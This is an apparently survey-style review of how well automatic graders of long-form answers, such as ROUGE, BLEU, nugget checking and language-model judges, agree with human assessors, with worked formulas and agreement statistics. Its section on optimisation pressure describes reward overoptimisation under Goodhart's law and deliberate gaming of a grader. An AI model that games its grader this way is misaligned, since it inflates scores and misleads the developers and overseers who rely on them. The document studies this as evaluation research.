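# How far automatic graders of long-form model answers can be trusted once models are optimised against them

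## What an automatic grader of long answers is, and how its validity is judged

An automatic grader is a program that scores an answer without a person reading it. Developers of language models use graders to compare models, to check whether a change has improved a system, and to supply the score that a model learns from in training. Grading short factual answers is fairly simple, because the program can look for the right name or date. Grading long-form answers is much harder. These run to a paragraph or more and respond to questions such as why people go bald on the top of the head but not at the sides. The standard for such answers is a human assessor's judgement, and the grader's score is valid to the extent that it matches that judgement.

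### Why long answers are hard to mark

Many different texts can answer the same question correctly. Dietz (2024), in *A Workbench for Autograding Retrieve/Generate Systems*, points out that even one system, asked the same thing twice, will return two slightly different responses, so answers that people have already marked are of little use for marking the next one. A list of acceptable replies works for "Where was George Washington born?", but it is less clear what would work for the arguments for and against gun control. Breck, Burger and colleagues, who built an early grader for question-answering systems, raised the gun control example in *How to Evaluate Your Question Answering System Every Day* and left open whether a list of topics would be enough.

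Quality also has several parts, which can vary separately. An answer can be entirely true but omit half of what the reader needed, or cover everything but include too much padding. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) therefore asked people to rate each answer separately for correctness and for informativeness, meaning enough relevant content without excessive redundancy.

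Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired experts in seven fields to choose between two answers and explain their choice. The experts mentioned factual accuracy most often, but ease of understanding was the most frequent deciding factor. Completeness was decisive twice as often for them as for the non-specialist workers in an earlier project. On a question about baldness, one expert preferred an answer that gave hormonal and environmental causes to one that set out a single theory, but noted that both had missed genetics. A program that compares each answer with a fixed reference answer would have trouble reproducing that judgement. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, which explains the demand for a faster method.

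### Three families of grader

The oldest graders count how many words or short word sequences an answer shares with an answer key written by a person, which for a long answer is usually a reference text. The most common are BLEU, from machine translation (2002), and ROUGE, from text summarisation (2004). Such graders are fast, cost almost nothing and always give the same answer the same score, but they mark down correct answers that use different words. Later measures such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of meaning instead of words. They still need a key, and Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey of these methods, *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, that two sentences with opposite meanings can be scored as similar.

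Nugget checking replaces the reference text with a list of facts. Dietz cites the common definition of a nugget as "the smallest portion of text that constitutes relevant information in and of itself". In her software, one nugget for the question of when rock and roll began is "Early 1950s innovation". The score is the share of listed nuggets that the answer contains, whatever their wording or order. A person once had to check every new system's answers for these facts, but a language model can now do it. A close variant uses a list of exam questions, and the answer earns credit for each question that a reader could answer from it. A plain count of nuggets does not penalise padding or false statements that appear alongside the listed facts.

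A language-model grader is a language model prompted to judge answers. The prompt may contain only the question and the answer, or it may add a reference answer or a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, written for one question, that the grader marks as met or unmet. Some graders give a score, and others choose the better of two answers. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, reports that rubric grading is already used in health applications. Language-model graders can cover accuracy, completeness and clarity in one pass, but irrelevant features of the prompt can change their verdicts. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models compare 4,000 pairs of answers twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time. Depending on the model, between 11 and 22 per cent of the comparisons gave inconsistent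 results. The families of graders also overlap, since a language model that checks nuggets is a language-model grader.

### Checking a grader against people

To validate a grader, researchers collect answers from several systems, have both the grader and human assessors score them, and correlate the two sets of scores. Answer-level agreement is how closely the grader and assessors agree on single answers, and system-level agreement is how closely they agree on the ranking of systems after each system's scores are averaged over many questions. A published claim that a grader "correlates well with human judgement" can refer to either. According to the survey by Oliva and colleagues, BLEU and ROUGE were originally validated at system level, while Prometheus, a language model trained to apply rubrics, was validated on single texts.

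System-level agreement is usually higher than question-level agreement, because averaging reduces random error. Suppose a grader's score typically misses the assessors' score by 0.3 at random, on a scale from 0 to 1, and one system is truly better than another by 0.1. On a single question, the error in the difference between the two systems' scores is about 0.42, four times the true gap, so the grader picks the better system only a little more often than chance. Over 400 questions, the error in the average difference shrinks to about 0.02, and the better system almost always scores higher.

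*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models plan experiments, found that a language-model grader's scores correlated more strongly with those of two experts when comparing whole models than when judging single pieces of reasoning. The correlations were 0.86 and 0.92 for whole models, and 0.59 and 0.72 for single pieces of reasoning.

Averaging does not remove errors that all go the same way. If a grader gives extra credit for length and one system always writes long answers, that system's scores will be too high however many questions are used. The study by Han and Kim contains a case of persistent error, whatever its cause. They tested five graders against votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models. The graders agreed only weakly with single votes (median Cohen's kappa was 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement),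 but two of them ranked the nine systems almost as the voters did. A third, GPT-6 Luna, failed to reproduce the voters' preference reliably on 16 of 23 pairs of systems, even with as many as 100 verdicts per pair. The study is small, and the kappa values probably understate the graders' accuracy because single votes are noisy. Still, the study shows that low agreement on individual answers can go with either a good ranking or a bad one.

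Studies of system-level agreement mostly report Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that counts pairs. Take five systems, which the assessors rank A, B, C, D, E and the grader ranks A, C, B, D, E. Five systems make ten pairs. Grader and assessors order nine of them the same way and one, B and C, differently. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in a different order, divided by the total:

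τ = (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8

When there are no ties, Kendall's tau equals 1 minus twice the share of pairs that the two rankings order differently. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they differ on half the pairs, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Tau can make agreement look closer than it is, so it helps to convert it back into pairs. Han and Kim's nine systems form 36 pairs, so the best graders' tau of 0.89 corresponds to two pairs in the wrong order, the median of 0.67 to six, and the lowest, 0.17, to fifteen.

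Tau counts every pair equally. If the grader in the example had swapped A and B instead of B and C, tau would still be 0.8, but the grader would have named the wrong winner. Pairs that are easy to order also raise tau. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, observe that validation studies typically include systems of very different quality, whereas researchers use the metric to compare a new system with a slightly weaker predecessor. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, found this effect in an evaluation of passage retrieval, the task of finding relevant text for a query. Tau between a language-model grader and human assessors was 0.89 across all 75 systems but 0.51 among the 20 best, which means that the grader and the assessors ordered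 about a quarter of the pairs in the top 20 differently. Only 27 queries had human judgements, so some of the drop may be noise. For choosing between two strong systems, 0.51 is still the more relevant figure.

### Disagreement among assessors

Disagreement between experts limits how closely a grader can agree with them. Suppose two experts choose the same answer in 75 of 100 comparisons. A grader can agree with both experts on those 75, but with only one of them on the other 25, so its average agreement with an expert cannot exceed 87.5 per cent. Experts disagree considerably about long answers. In the study by Xu and colleagues, agreement between experts in the same field ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history, on a scale similar to Cohen's kappa. Xu and colleagues attributed the disagreement to experts valuing different properties of the answers, rather than to carelessness.

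For numerical scores, classical test theory gives the highest correlation that even a perfect grader can reach with human scores. This ceiling is the square root of α, the reliability of the human scores, which is the share of their variation that is not rater noise. Averaging over many raters raises the ceiling considerably. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 raters scored the fluency of spoken English. Their average had a reliability of 0.979, so a perfect grader could reach a correlation of 0.99 with it, but a single trained rater reached only 0.62. A grader that reached 0.7 would match the average better than one trained rater but would still be well below the ceiling.

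*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) shows that agreement between two single raters is generally below the true ceiling on a grader's agreement with people, and that the gap widens as the raters get noisier. The common claim that a grader agrees with people as well as people agree with each other is therefore weaker than it sounds.

The same limit applies to rankings. Deutsch and colleagues repeatedly drew two random sets of documents from the same human-judged collections and ranked the systems on each. The two human rankings reached a tau of only about 0.8 to 0.85. Rankings were more stable in the 1999 question-answering track of TREC, a series of evaluations of search technology. Breck and colleagues report that the ranking by a single assessor had an average tau of 0.956 with the official ranking, which used three assessors per question. Their own word-counting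 grader reached 0.920, which is more fairly compared with 0.956 than with 1.

Adding more graders does not solve the problem, because they can share a standard that differs from the human raters' standard. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 language-model graders with human raters on material in eight languages. On subjective criteria, the graders agreed with one another as much as the humans did among themselves, but their agreement with the humans was only 58 to 66 per cent of the level among the humans.

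### Optimisation pressure

The discussion so far applies to a grader that measures answers without affecting them. Optimisation pressure is any process that favours answers or systems because the grader scores them highly, and its strength varies.

The mildest form of optimisation against a grader is using it to choose among finished models. For example, a company might grade six models and pick the one with the highest score. This doesn't change any model's answers, and the worst that can happen is that the winner came first because of the grader's errors.

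To tune a system, developers alter a prompt or a component, score the result, keep the change if the score rose, and repeat. Breck and colleagues built their grader for this daily cycle, not for official comparisons between teams. After many rounds, the system contains every change that raised the score, including any that no reader would count as an improvement.

Best-of-n draws n answers to the same question and keeps the one the grader scores highest. It does not average scores over many answers, as a system-level comparison does, so a grader with excellent system-level agreement but poor answer-level agreement may be a bad choice for best-of-n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used values of n up to 60,000 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

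In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the grader's score serves as the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Each round starts from the model the previous round produced, so over many rounds the answers can become very different from any on which people checked the grader.

The last form is deliberate gaming, in which someone who knows how the grader works designs answers or systems to exploit it. Clarke and Dietz describe a retrieval system designed this way that ranked 5th under the automatic grader and 28th under human assessors.

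The order is only approximate. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves a model's output much further from its starting point than best-of-n does for a comparable gain, so this distance cannot be used to compare optimisation pressure across methods. A long training run may also find weaknesses in a grader that a person trying to cheat would miss.

Researchers usually validate a grader on answers that were neither selected by it nor produced by a model trained against it. Relying on the result during tuning or training assumes that agreement measured before optimisation predicts agreement after it. Whether it does is the central question about these graders, and Gao and colleagues give a reason for doubt. They optimised against one learned score and checked the results with a second, more trusted one. The trusted score rose at first, then fell while the optimised score kept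 climbing, an example of Goodhart's law. Since some optimisation did improve the answers, at least by the trusted score, a useful answer to the central question has to specify how much optimisation is applied and what kind.

### Inflated scores and wrong rankings

A grader can disagree with assessors by inflating scores, which means scoring answers higher than their quality warrants, or by ranking a worse system above a better one. Suppose assessors would give two systems 0.60 and 0.55. A grader that adds 0.10 to both inflates the scores but keeps the order. If it adds 0.10 only to the second system, perhaps because that system's developers tuned it on the grader, the second system scores 0.65 and wrongly ranks first.

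Inflating all scores equally does little harm to comparisons between systems. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, scored the same answers with several language-model graders and found that stricter graders gave lower scores but ranked the systems in the same order. Inflation does matter to anyone who reads the score as a pass mark or as the size of an improvement, and correlation can't detect it, because adding a constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. Because a high correlation alone does not guarantee human-like judgement, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 language-model graders in two steps. The first found that 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, and the second, based on kappa, found human-level agreement in 27 of those 36.

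Optimisation can produce both failures at once, even when the answers improve. Clarke and Dietz simulated what would happen if every retrieval system used the official grader to reorder its results before submission. The systems improved under human assessment, but the grader scored twelve of them above 0.95, while human judgements put them between 0.68 and 0.72 on the same scale. Among the top 60 systems, the share of pairs that the grader and the human assessors ranked differently rose from about 8 to 18 per cent.

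## Agreement studies: n-gram overlap with an answer key

In some published tests, word-overlap scores such as ROUGE and BLEU have correlations above 0.9 with human assessors, while in others they do little better than chance. The tests used different kinds of answers, and some compared whole systems while others compared single answers. The gaps in quality to be detected also varied a great deal. Because of these differences, the conflicting results could all be correct.

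### How ROUGE and BLEU work

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. In its original form, ROUGE-N is the share of the key's n-grams that also occur in the answer:

ROUGE-N recall = (n-grams shared by answer and key) / (n-grams in the key)

A repeated n-gram counts only as often as it occurs in both texts. Recall divides this shared count by the number of n-grams in the key, so adding words to an answer can never lower it. Many researchers therefore report F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision divides the same count by the number of n-grams in the answer. Recall and F1 can differ widely for long answers. If an answer repeats a seven-word key exactly and then adds 93 words of sound explanation, its ROUGE-1 recall is 1, but its precision is 0.07 and its F1 is 0.13. Xian and colleagues found that string-matching scores tended to penalise longer answers.

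ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words, the key has m words and the answer has k words, then:

R = L / m

P = L / k

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × R × P / (R + β² × P)

A larger β gives recall more weight, and β = 1 gives the ordinary F1.

BLEU starts from precision. For each n from 1 to 4, pₙ is the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the key. BLEU is the geometric mean of the four shares, multiplied by a brevity penalty (BP):

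BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if k > m, and exp(1 − m/k) otherwise

Without the penalty, an answer of one correct word would get perfect one-word precision. Developers normally add up the counts over a whole test set before taking the mean, because otherwise a short answer that shares no four-word sequence with its key would score zero.

If the answer key is "aspirin lowers the risk of heart attack", the false answer "aspirin raises the risk of heart attack" matches it on six of seven words, four of six word pairs, three of five three-word sequences and two of four four-word sequences. Its BLEU score, the fourth root of the product of these fractions, is about 0.64. The sound answer "people who take it have fewer cardiac events" shares no words with the key.

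| Score | False answer | Sound answer |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.86 | 0 |
| ROUGE-2 recall | 0.67 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L (β = 1) | 0.86 | 0 |
| BLEU | 0.64 | 0 |

The formulas give "lowers" no more weight than "the", although changing "lowers" reverses the meaning. A second key can raise the sound answer's score and still leave it below the false answer's. If the key's author adds "people who take aspirin have fewer heart attacks", the sound answer shares five of that key's eight words, which gives it a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.63, compared with 0.86 for the false answer.

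This is an extreme case. Wrong answers usually differ from the key in more than one word, and right answers usually repeat some of its terms. Only a comparison with human judgements can show how often overlap picks out the better answer in practice.

### Early validation

The papers that introduced BLEU and ROUGE tested them by ranking whole systems. Papineni, Roukos, Ward and Zhu introduced BLEU in 2002 and tried it on English translations of Chinese news by three commercial programs and two people. BLEU correlated at 0.99 with the average ratings of judges who read only the English, and at 0.96 with those of judges who also knew Chinese. Each correlation covers only five points, two of them human translators at a time when programs translated poorly, so a high figure was fairly easy to reach.

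Chin-Yew Lin's 2004 tests of ROUGE used more systems, with data from the Document Understanding Conferences, a US series of summarisation evaluations. Assessors had estimated how much of a human summary's content each system's summary covered. For 100-word summaries of single articles, ROUGE-2's correlation with the assessors' estimates was 0.84 across 12 systems in the 2001 data and 0.99 across 14 systems in the 2002 data. Correlations were generally lower for summaries of several documents at once.

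Jimmy Lin and Dina Demner-Fushman brought the method to question answering in 2005 with a program called Pourpre. They used TREC's definition questions, which asked for the important facts about a person, organisation or thing. TREC's assessors had a list of these facts, called nuggets, and decided by hand whether each one appeared in an answer. Pourpre instead scores each nugget by the share of its words that appear in the answer. An answer that contains "1950s" but not "early" or "innovation" would get a third of the credit for the nugget "Early 1950s innovation".

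Pourpre's ranking of 54 sets of answers from TREC 2003 had a Kendall's tau of 0.89 with the official ranking, and its ranking of 63 sets from TREC 2004 had a tau of 0.83. The best ROUGE variants reached 0.82 and 0.79 on the same data. A tau of 0.83 means the program and the assessors ordered about 8 per cent of pairs differently, which is good agreement for such a simple method.

Conditions in TREC probably favoured n-gram overlap. Most systems of the time answered by extracting sentences from a fixed newspaper collection, and the assessors drew their nuggets from the same material, so a correct answer often contained the nugget's own words. Language models compose their own sentences, so their correct answers are less likely to share the nugget's wording.

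BioASQ, a yearly challenge in biomedical question answering, collects both kinds of score for paragraph-length "ideal answers" from more recent systems. The organisers compute ROUGE against answers written by experts, and biomedical experts rate the submissions for recall, precision, repetition and readability. The experts' ratings determine the official ranking, so the organisers evidently do not regard ROUGE as a substitute for them.

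### Contrary findings on long answers

In 2023 Xu and colleagues found that the answer with the higher ROUGE score was also the one the expert had chosen in 58 per cent of the 109 pairs they tested, using expert preferences they had collected. Chance would give 50 per cent, and the experts agreed with one another 80 per cent of the time. With so few pairs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for ROUGE runs from about 49 to 67 per cent, so the result doesn't clearly beat chance. Always picking the longer answer matched the experts' choice 68 per cent of the time.

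Xu and colleagues also reused larger sets of judgements by non-specialists from two 2021 projects, WebGPT and *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*. WebGPT was an OpenAI model that searched the web before answering. In *Hurdles*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer had already found that random or copied answers can score well on ROUGE. Across the four groups of comparisons in these data, ROUGE matched the human choice between 43 and 53 per cent of the time. The average weighted by group size is 52 per cent over 3,349 pairs, which is barely above chance, and a small sample can no longer explain the result.

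Some raters also judged which answer was more factual, and ROUGE matched their choice 46, 40 and 51 per cent of the time in three groups totalling 469 pairs. The aspirin example suggests a reason for this low agreement, because an answer can repeat most of the key's words and still get the decisive fact wrong.

One possible objection is that the keys may have been incomplete. For the expert data, Xu and colleagues used other answers from Reddit, where the questions had appeared, and an overlap score can't be expected to work well if the key omits half of what matters. Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this problem in *LFQA-E*, which has about 1,600 questions in English and Chinese and more than 7,300 pairs of answers. The Chinese questions came from examinations, with keys written by teachers and professors. The English questions and keys came from Reddit, but two annotators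 reviewed each key and the researchers discarded any that either annotator considered invalid.

The annotators' task also suited overlap scores better. They identified the key's important points, looked for them in each answer, and chose the more complete answer or declared a tie, rather than giving an overall preference. ROUGE-1 still matched their verdict in only 55.5 per cent of the English comparisons and 49.7 per cent of the Chinese ones. Three other people with doctorates, who judged the same material, matched it in 83.3 and 76.5 per cent. Word overlap was therefore unreliable even with better keys and verdicts based on coverage.

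These percentages need careful interpretation. Two answers count as tied under ROUGE only when their scores are equal to three decimal places, so it gets nearly every true tie wrong, and 55.5 per cent on a three-way choice is not directly comparable with 58 per cent on a two-way one. Fan and colleagues also had GPT-4o clean up and paraphrase the human-written answers, which can change their overlap with the key without changing the content. Most importantly, they deliberately chose answers of similar quality, using human answers with similar marks or numbers of upvotes and model answers from two models of comparable ability.

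More sophisticated graders were also often wrong on these pairs. The highest accuracy in the main comparison was 66.8 per cent in English, from a model trained specifically to grade, and 58.9 per cent in Chinese, from o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. ROUGE's poor result is therefore partly due to the difficulty of the pairs. But people reached 83.3 per cent in English, against 55.5 for ROUGE, so they could still find differences that word overlap missed. Fan and colleagues suggest that long answers on the same topic share much of their vocabulary, and that extra material dilutes the few points that separate them.

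### Answers made of names

*CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable recent result. Its questions concern facts well known in Czechia, Slovakia or Ukraine but not elsewhere, such as which Prague metro line is the oldest. Five language models answered the text questions in the local language and in English, and two annotators judged every answer. The correlations below are averages over the six combinations of country and language.

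Across whole systems, the Pearson correlation with the share of answers judged correct was 0.92 for ROUGE-L, 0.88 for BLEU and 0.93 for chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters instead of words. Libovický and colleagues describe the overlap scores as correlating above 0.85. That holds for Pearson's correlation, which uses the sizes of the scores, but Spearman's rank correlations are lower, at 0.83 for ROUGE-L, 0.73 for BLEU and 0.87 for chrF.

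They attribute the good results to the large number of names in the answers. This is plausible because a name has few acceptable alternatives. If the key is "The C line", an answer that gives another line misses the decisive word, which is a third of the key. In the aspirin example, the decisive word was only a seventh of the key, and an answer could be correct without using any of the seven words.

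However, CUS-QA provides little evidence about long answers, because its keys for text questions average 19 to 34 characters and at most 14 per cent of them are full sentences. A study would need longer answers to both closed and open questions to separate the effect of answer type from that of length.

Xian and colleagues provide such a comparison. They had seven language models answer questions from three collections and asked people to rate 2,079 of the answers. WikiEval contains factual questions based on Wikipedia pages. ASQA contains ambiguous factual questions, so a good answer has to cover several readings. ANTIQUE contains open-ended questions from users of Yahoo! Answers. They correlated ROUGE-L with the human ratings for each model and gave an overall figure for each collection.

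| Collection | Kind of question | Overall correlation (Spearman) | Mean of the seven models' correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiEval | factual | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ASQA | ambiguous, factual | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| ANTIQUE | open-ended | −0.08 | 0.06 |

The order is the same in both columns. BERTScore, which compares meaning, also did well on WikiEval (0.56) and badly on ANTIQUE (−0.24), so open questions cause trouble for meaning-based scores as well as for literal word matching. Good answers can say something different from the key, which is a problem for any score that compares an answer with a single key.

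Results for single models are noisier. On ASQA, ROUGE-L's correlation ranged from −0.02 for Llama 3 8B to 0.53 for Mistral 7B, but each model had only about 50 rated answers, so much of that range could be chance. The gap between WikiEval and ANTIQUE is more convincing, because ROUGE-L did better on WikiEval for all seven models. The collections also differ in other ways, including the source of their keys, so the gap may not be due to answer type alone.

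ASQA also shows that string matching can work when the program looks for the right strings. Each ASQA question comes with a short answer for each of its possible interpretations. Exact match checks only whether these short answers appear in the long one. Its overall correlation with the human ratings was 0.41, against 0.11 for ROUGE-L on the same answers.

### Single answers and whole systems

In CUS-QA, Libovický and colleagues measured agreement across systems and across single answers using the same answers and judgements, so the two can be compared directly. For text questions, ROUGE-L's rank correlation with the annotators was 0.83 across systems but 0.48 across single answers. For chrF, the figures were 0.87 and 0.59. Even where answers consist mainly of names, overlap is a much weaker guide to whether a particular answer is correct than to how systems rank.

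The average of 0.48 also hides large differences between languages. ROUGE-L's answer-level correlation was 0.66 for Czech questions asked in Czech but only 0.15 for Ukrainian questions asked in Ukrainian. On those Ukrainian answers chrF still reached 0.63, which suggests the problem lay in how ROUGE-L split or compared the words rather than in the answers.

Studies also mean different things by agreement on single texts. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021), an earlier paper by Deutsch and colleagues, gives a definition for summaries that carries over directly to answers. Let x be the automatic score and z the human score of one system's answer to one question:

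r(summary) = mean, over questions, of the correlation between x and z across the systems' answers to that question

The summary-level figure comes from comparing only answers to the same question, whereas Xian and colleagues' figures for single models come from comparing one model's answers to different questions. Some answer keys are easier to match than others, so ROUGE can vary between questions for reasons unrelated to quality. Best-of-n selection compares answers to the same question. The pairwise tests by Xu and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues are closest to this use, and they gave some of the worst results for ROUGE.

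Even with results this weak, a metric can rank systems correctly if its errors are independent. Suppose one system gives the better answer to each of 400 questions, and ROUGE scores the better answer higher 55 per cent of the time. A developer who counts which system wins more questions will then find the better system ahead about 97 times in 100. Xu and colleagues found that when ROUGE compared human-written with model-written answers from *Hurdles*, its accuracy was 43 per cent. At that rate, the worse system would win almost every time. When pairwise accuracy is this close to 50 per cent, a small bias is enough to reverse the ranking.

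### Close competitors

Agreement also depends on how much the systems differ in quality. The English questions about Slovakia in CUS-QA are a small example. The table lists each model's ROUGE-L score and the share of its answers that annotators judged correct.

| Model | Judged correct | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% | 0.298 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 32.9% | 0.180 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 30.8% | 0.158 |
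| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% | 0.186 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.9% | 0.101 |

ROUGE-L puts the right models first and last but places Llama 3.1 8B above two models that people judged more accurate. It correctly orders all seven pairs that involve the best or worst model, but only one of the three pairs among the middle models. The rank correlation is still 0.7, mostly because of the seven easier pairs. With only five systems, one swap of neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, so small differences between published correlations of this kind mean little.

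Deutsch and colleagues measured the effect more thoroughly on summaries of news articles. They used SummEval, which covers 16 systems, and REALSumm, which covers 25. In both, people had judged 100 summaries from each system. Over all pairs of systems, ROUGE-1 had a tau of 0.45 with the human ranking in SummEval and 0.73 in REALSumm. When they kept only the pairs whose ROUGE-1 scores differed by less than half a point on a 100-point scale, tau fell to 0.08 and 0.0 respectively.

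They chose half a point because it was the average improvement over earlier systems reported in the recent papers they surveyed. In SummEval, about 24 of the 120 pairs were that close, and a tau of 0.08 corresponds to ordering 13 of them correctly and 11 incorrectly. The agreement over all pairs came mostly from systems that were 5 or 10 points apart. BERTScore was somewhat more robust. Its tau fell from 0.77 to 0.42 on the closest fifth of SummEval pairs.

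ROUGE may still carry some information about small improvements despite these results. Systems with nearly equal ROUGE scores are often nearly equal in quality, and 100 judged summaries may be too few to show which is better. If the human ranking of two close systems is partly due to chance, even a perfect metric would appear to perform badly on them. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge this and call for more human judgements that directly compare similar systems. Even without restricting the pairs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for ROUGE-2's tau in SummEval ran from −0.09 to 0.84 when scores were computed only on the judged summaries.

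They also partly defend the metric. Since agreement over all pairs is positive, a long series of reported improvements should produce better systems on average, even if many of them are illusory. This defence depends on the relation between score and quality staying the same as systems change, an assumption that matters more when developers train models directly on ROUGE or BLEU.

In the two main tests on long answers, GPT-4o, used as a grader, agreed with the verdict in 70.0 per cent of the expert comparisons from Xu and colleagues but only 57.5 per cent of those in LFQA-E. The closeness of the pairs in LFQA-E probably explains some of the difference. LFQA-E also allows ties, which account for some of the drop, since GPT-4o recognised only 9.2 per cent of the English ties and 14.6 per cent of the Chinese ones. A benchmark designed around close pairs should produce lower agreement, so the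 low ROUGE figures from LFQA-E are weak evidence of how well ROUGE separates good systems from bad ones.

The worst result in Xu and colleagues' data came from the 419 comparisons in *Hurdles* between human-written and model-written answers, where ROUGE matched the raters' choice in only 43 per cent of cases. The answers were usually not close in quality, since raters chose the human one 81 per cent of the time. The questions were open-ended, so a good human answer need not resemble the key, and a worse model answer may share more of the key's vocabulary. Here the type of answer seems to matter more than the size of the gap in quality. An overlap score that ranks one family of systems correctly may still fail on answers from a system or person that writes differently.

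## Agreement studies: nugget, rubric and language-model graders

Nugget and rubric graders check an answer against a list of content instead of looking for shared words. The list may name the wrong things, and the language model that matches it to the answer may misjudge what the answer contains. Some agreement studies automate only the matching and others also automate writing the list, which explains part of the difference between their results.

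### How nugget scoring works

Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, rebuilt TREC's manual nugget procedure around GPT-4o in a program called AutoNuggetizer. The program goes through passages relevant to the question and builds up a list of at most 30 short facts. It then labels each fact "vital", if a good answer must contain it, or "okay", if it is useful but not essential, and keeps the 20 most important. Next it compares an answer with the list and marks each nugget as fully supported, partly supported or not supported. The main score counts only vital nuggets and gives no credit for partial support:

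strict vital score = (vital nuggets the answer fully supports) / (all vital nuggets)

One test question was how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade between Europe, Africa and the Americas. Pradeep and colleagues show how the program marked one answer to this question on five of the nuggets it had generated.

| Nugget | Importance | Support in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans | vital | full |
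| Rulers waged wars to capture more slaves | vital | none |
| Rulers exchanged slaves for firearms | vital | partial |
| Rulers' involvement was crucial for the trade's scale | vital | full |
| The trade led to increased internal slavery | okay | partial |

On these five nuggets the strict vital score is 2/4, or 0.5, but it depends heavily on how the grader marks borderline cases. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) prints the full answer, which states that rulers exchanged captives for European goods, often luxury items or weapons. Another grader could reasonably have counted that as full support for the firearms nugget, which would have raised the score to 0.75.

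The choice of nuggets matters just as much. Human assessors edited a separate machine-made list for the same question, and only one of the five nuggets shown from their version is vital, that rulers sold slaves to European traders. The answer contains that nugget but none of the four okay ones, such as the sale of debtors and criminals, so its strict vital score on this sample is 1.0. The complete lists are longer, so neither figure is the answer's real score, but the example shows how much the score of an unchanged answer can vary with the choice of nuggets.

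Nugget recall measures only coverage, which can differ widely from accuracy. In the 2025 edition of the same evaluation, assessors also checked whether an answer's cited sources supported its sentences. The run with the best citation support (0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1) had the lowest nugget score (0.06) of the 20 runs graded by hand.

### How rubric scoring works

A rubric can include things that a list of facts cannot, such as asking a follow-up question or avoiding a dangerous suggestion. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative for something the answer should not do. The usual score is:

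rubric score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose a user describes chest pain. The rubric gives 8 points for advising emergency help at once, 4 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and −6 for suggesting that the user wait until the next day. An answer that only advises emergency help scores 8 of the 12 possible points, or 0.67. An answer that also says the user can wait if the pain eases meets the negative criterion too, so its score falls to 2/12, or 0.17.

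Nugget recall is the special case of rubric scoring in which all weights are equal and positive. Weights give a rubric's author more control, but they can also be wrong. A grader may judge every criterion correctly and still rank two answers in the wrong order because the author gave too many points to something readers care little about.

### Automatic and manual nuggets at TREC 2024

The largest test of nugget grading on long answers comes from TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds relevant passages and writes an answer from them. The questions came from Bing search logs, and answers could be up to 400 words. Assessors at NIST, the US standards agency that runs TREC, graded 45 runs (each one system's complete set of answers) on 56 questions.

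For 36 of the questions, the assessors started from a machine-made list of nuggets, which they corrected, cut and extended. For the other 20, they wrote the list themselves. In both cases they matched nuggets to answers by hand, without seeing any model's verdicts. Pradeep and colleagues then compared the assessors' scores with those of AutoNuggetizer, which had generated its own nuggets and matched them to the answers.

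On the strict vital score, the program's and the assessors' rankings of the 45 runs had a tau of 0.887 for questions with edited nuggets and 0.727 for questions with fully manual ones. This means they ordered about 56 of the 990 pairs of runs differently with edited nuggets, and about 135 with manual ones. Part of the drop in tau is due to there being fewer questions with manual nuggets. When Pradeep and colleagues used only 20 of the questions with edited nuggets, tau fell to 0.826.

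The remaining gap may arise because assessors who edit a machine's draft are likely to keep some of its choices, which makes it easier for a program of the same kind to agree with them. Pradeep and colleagues raise this possibility. The assessors spent about an hour editing per question, so they were not simply approving the lists, but 0.727 is still the better guide to how the program compares with people who work independently of it.

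Agreement on individual questions was much lower. When Pradeep and colleagues ranked the 45 runs separately for each question and averaged the taus, the average was between 0.36 and 0.54, depending on the human standard and on whether the score included okay nuggets. They conclude that the method is inadequate for finding what went wrong in a particular answer. Agreement was lower partly because an edited list had about nine vital nuggets, so the score could take only about ten values, and a single disputed match could move a run past many others.

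When assessors edited the nuggets and only the matching was automated, the average tau per question rose from 0.49 to 0.66. A team with an hour of human work available per question therefore gets more from spending it on the nugget list than on matching, because the list can be reused for every later system, while hand matching has to be repeated for each new answer.

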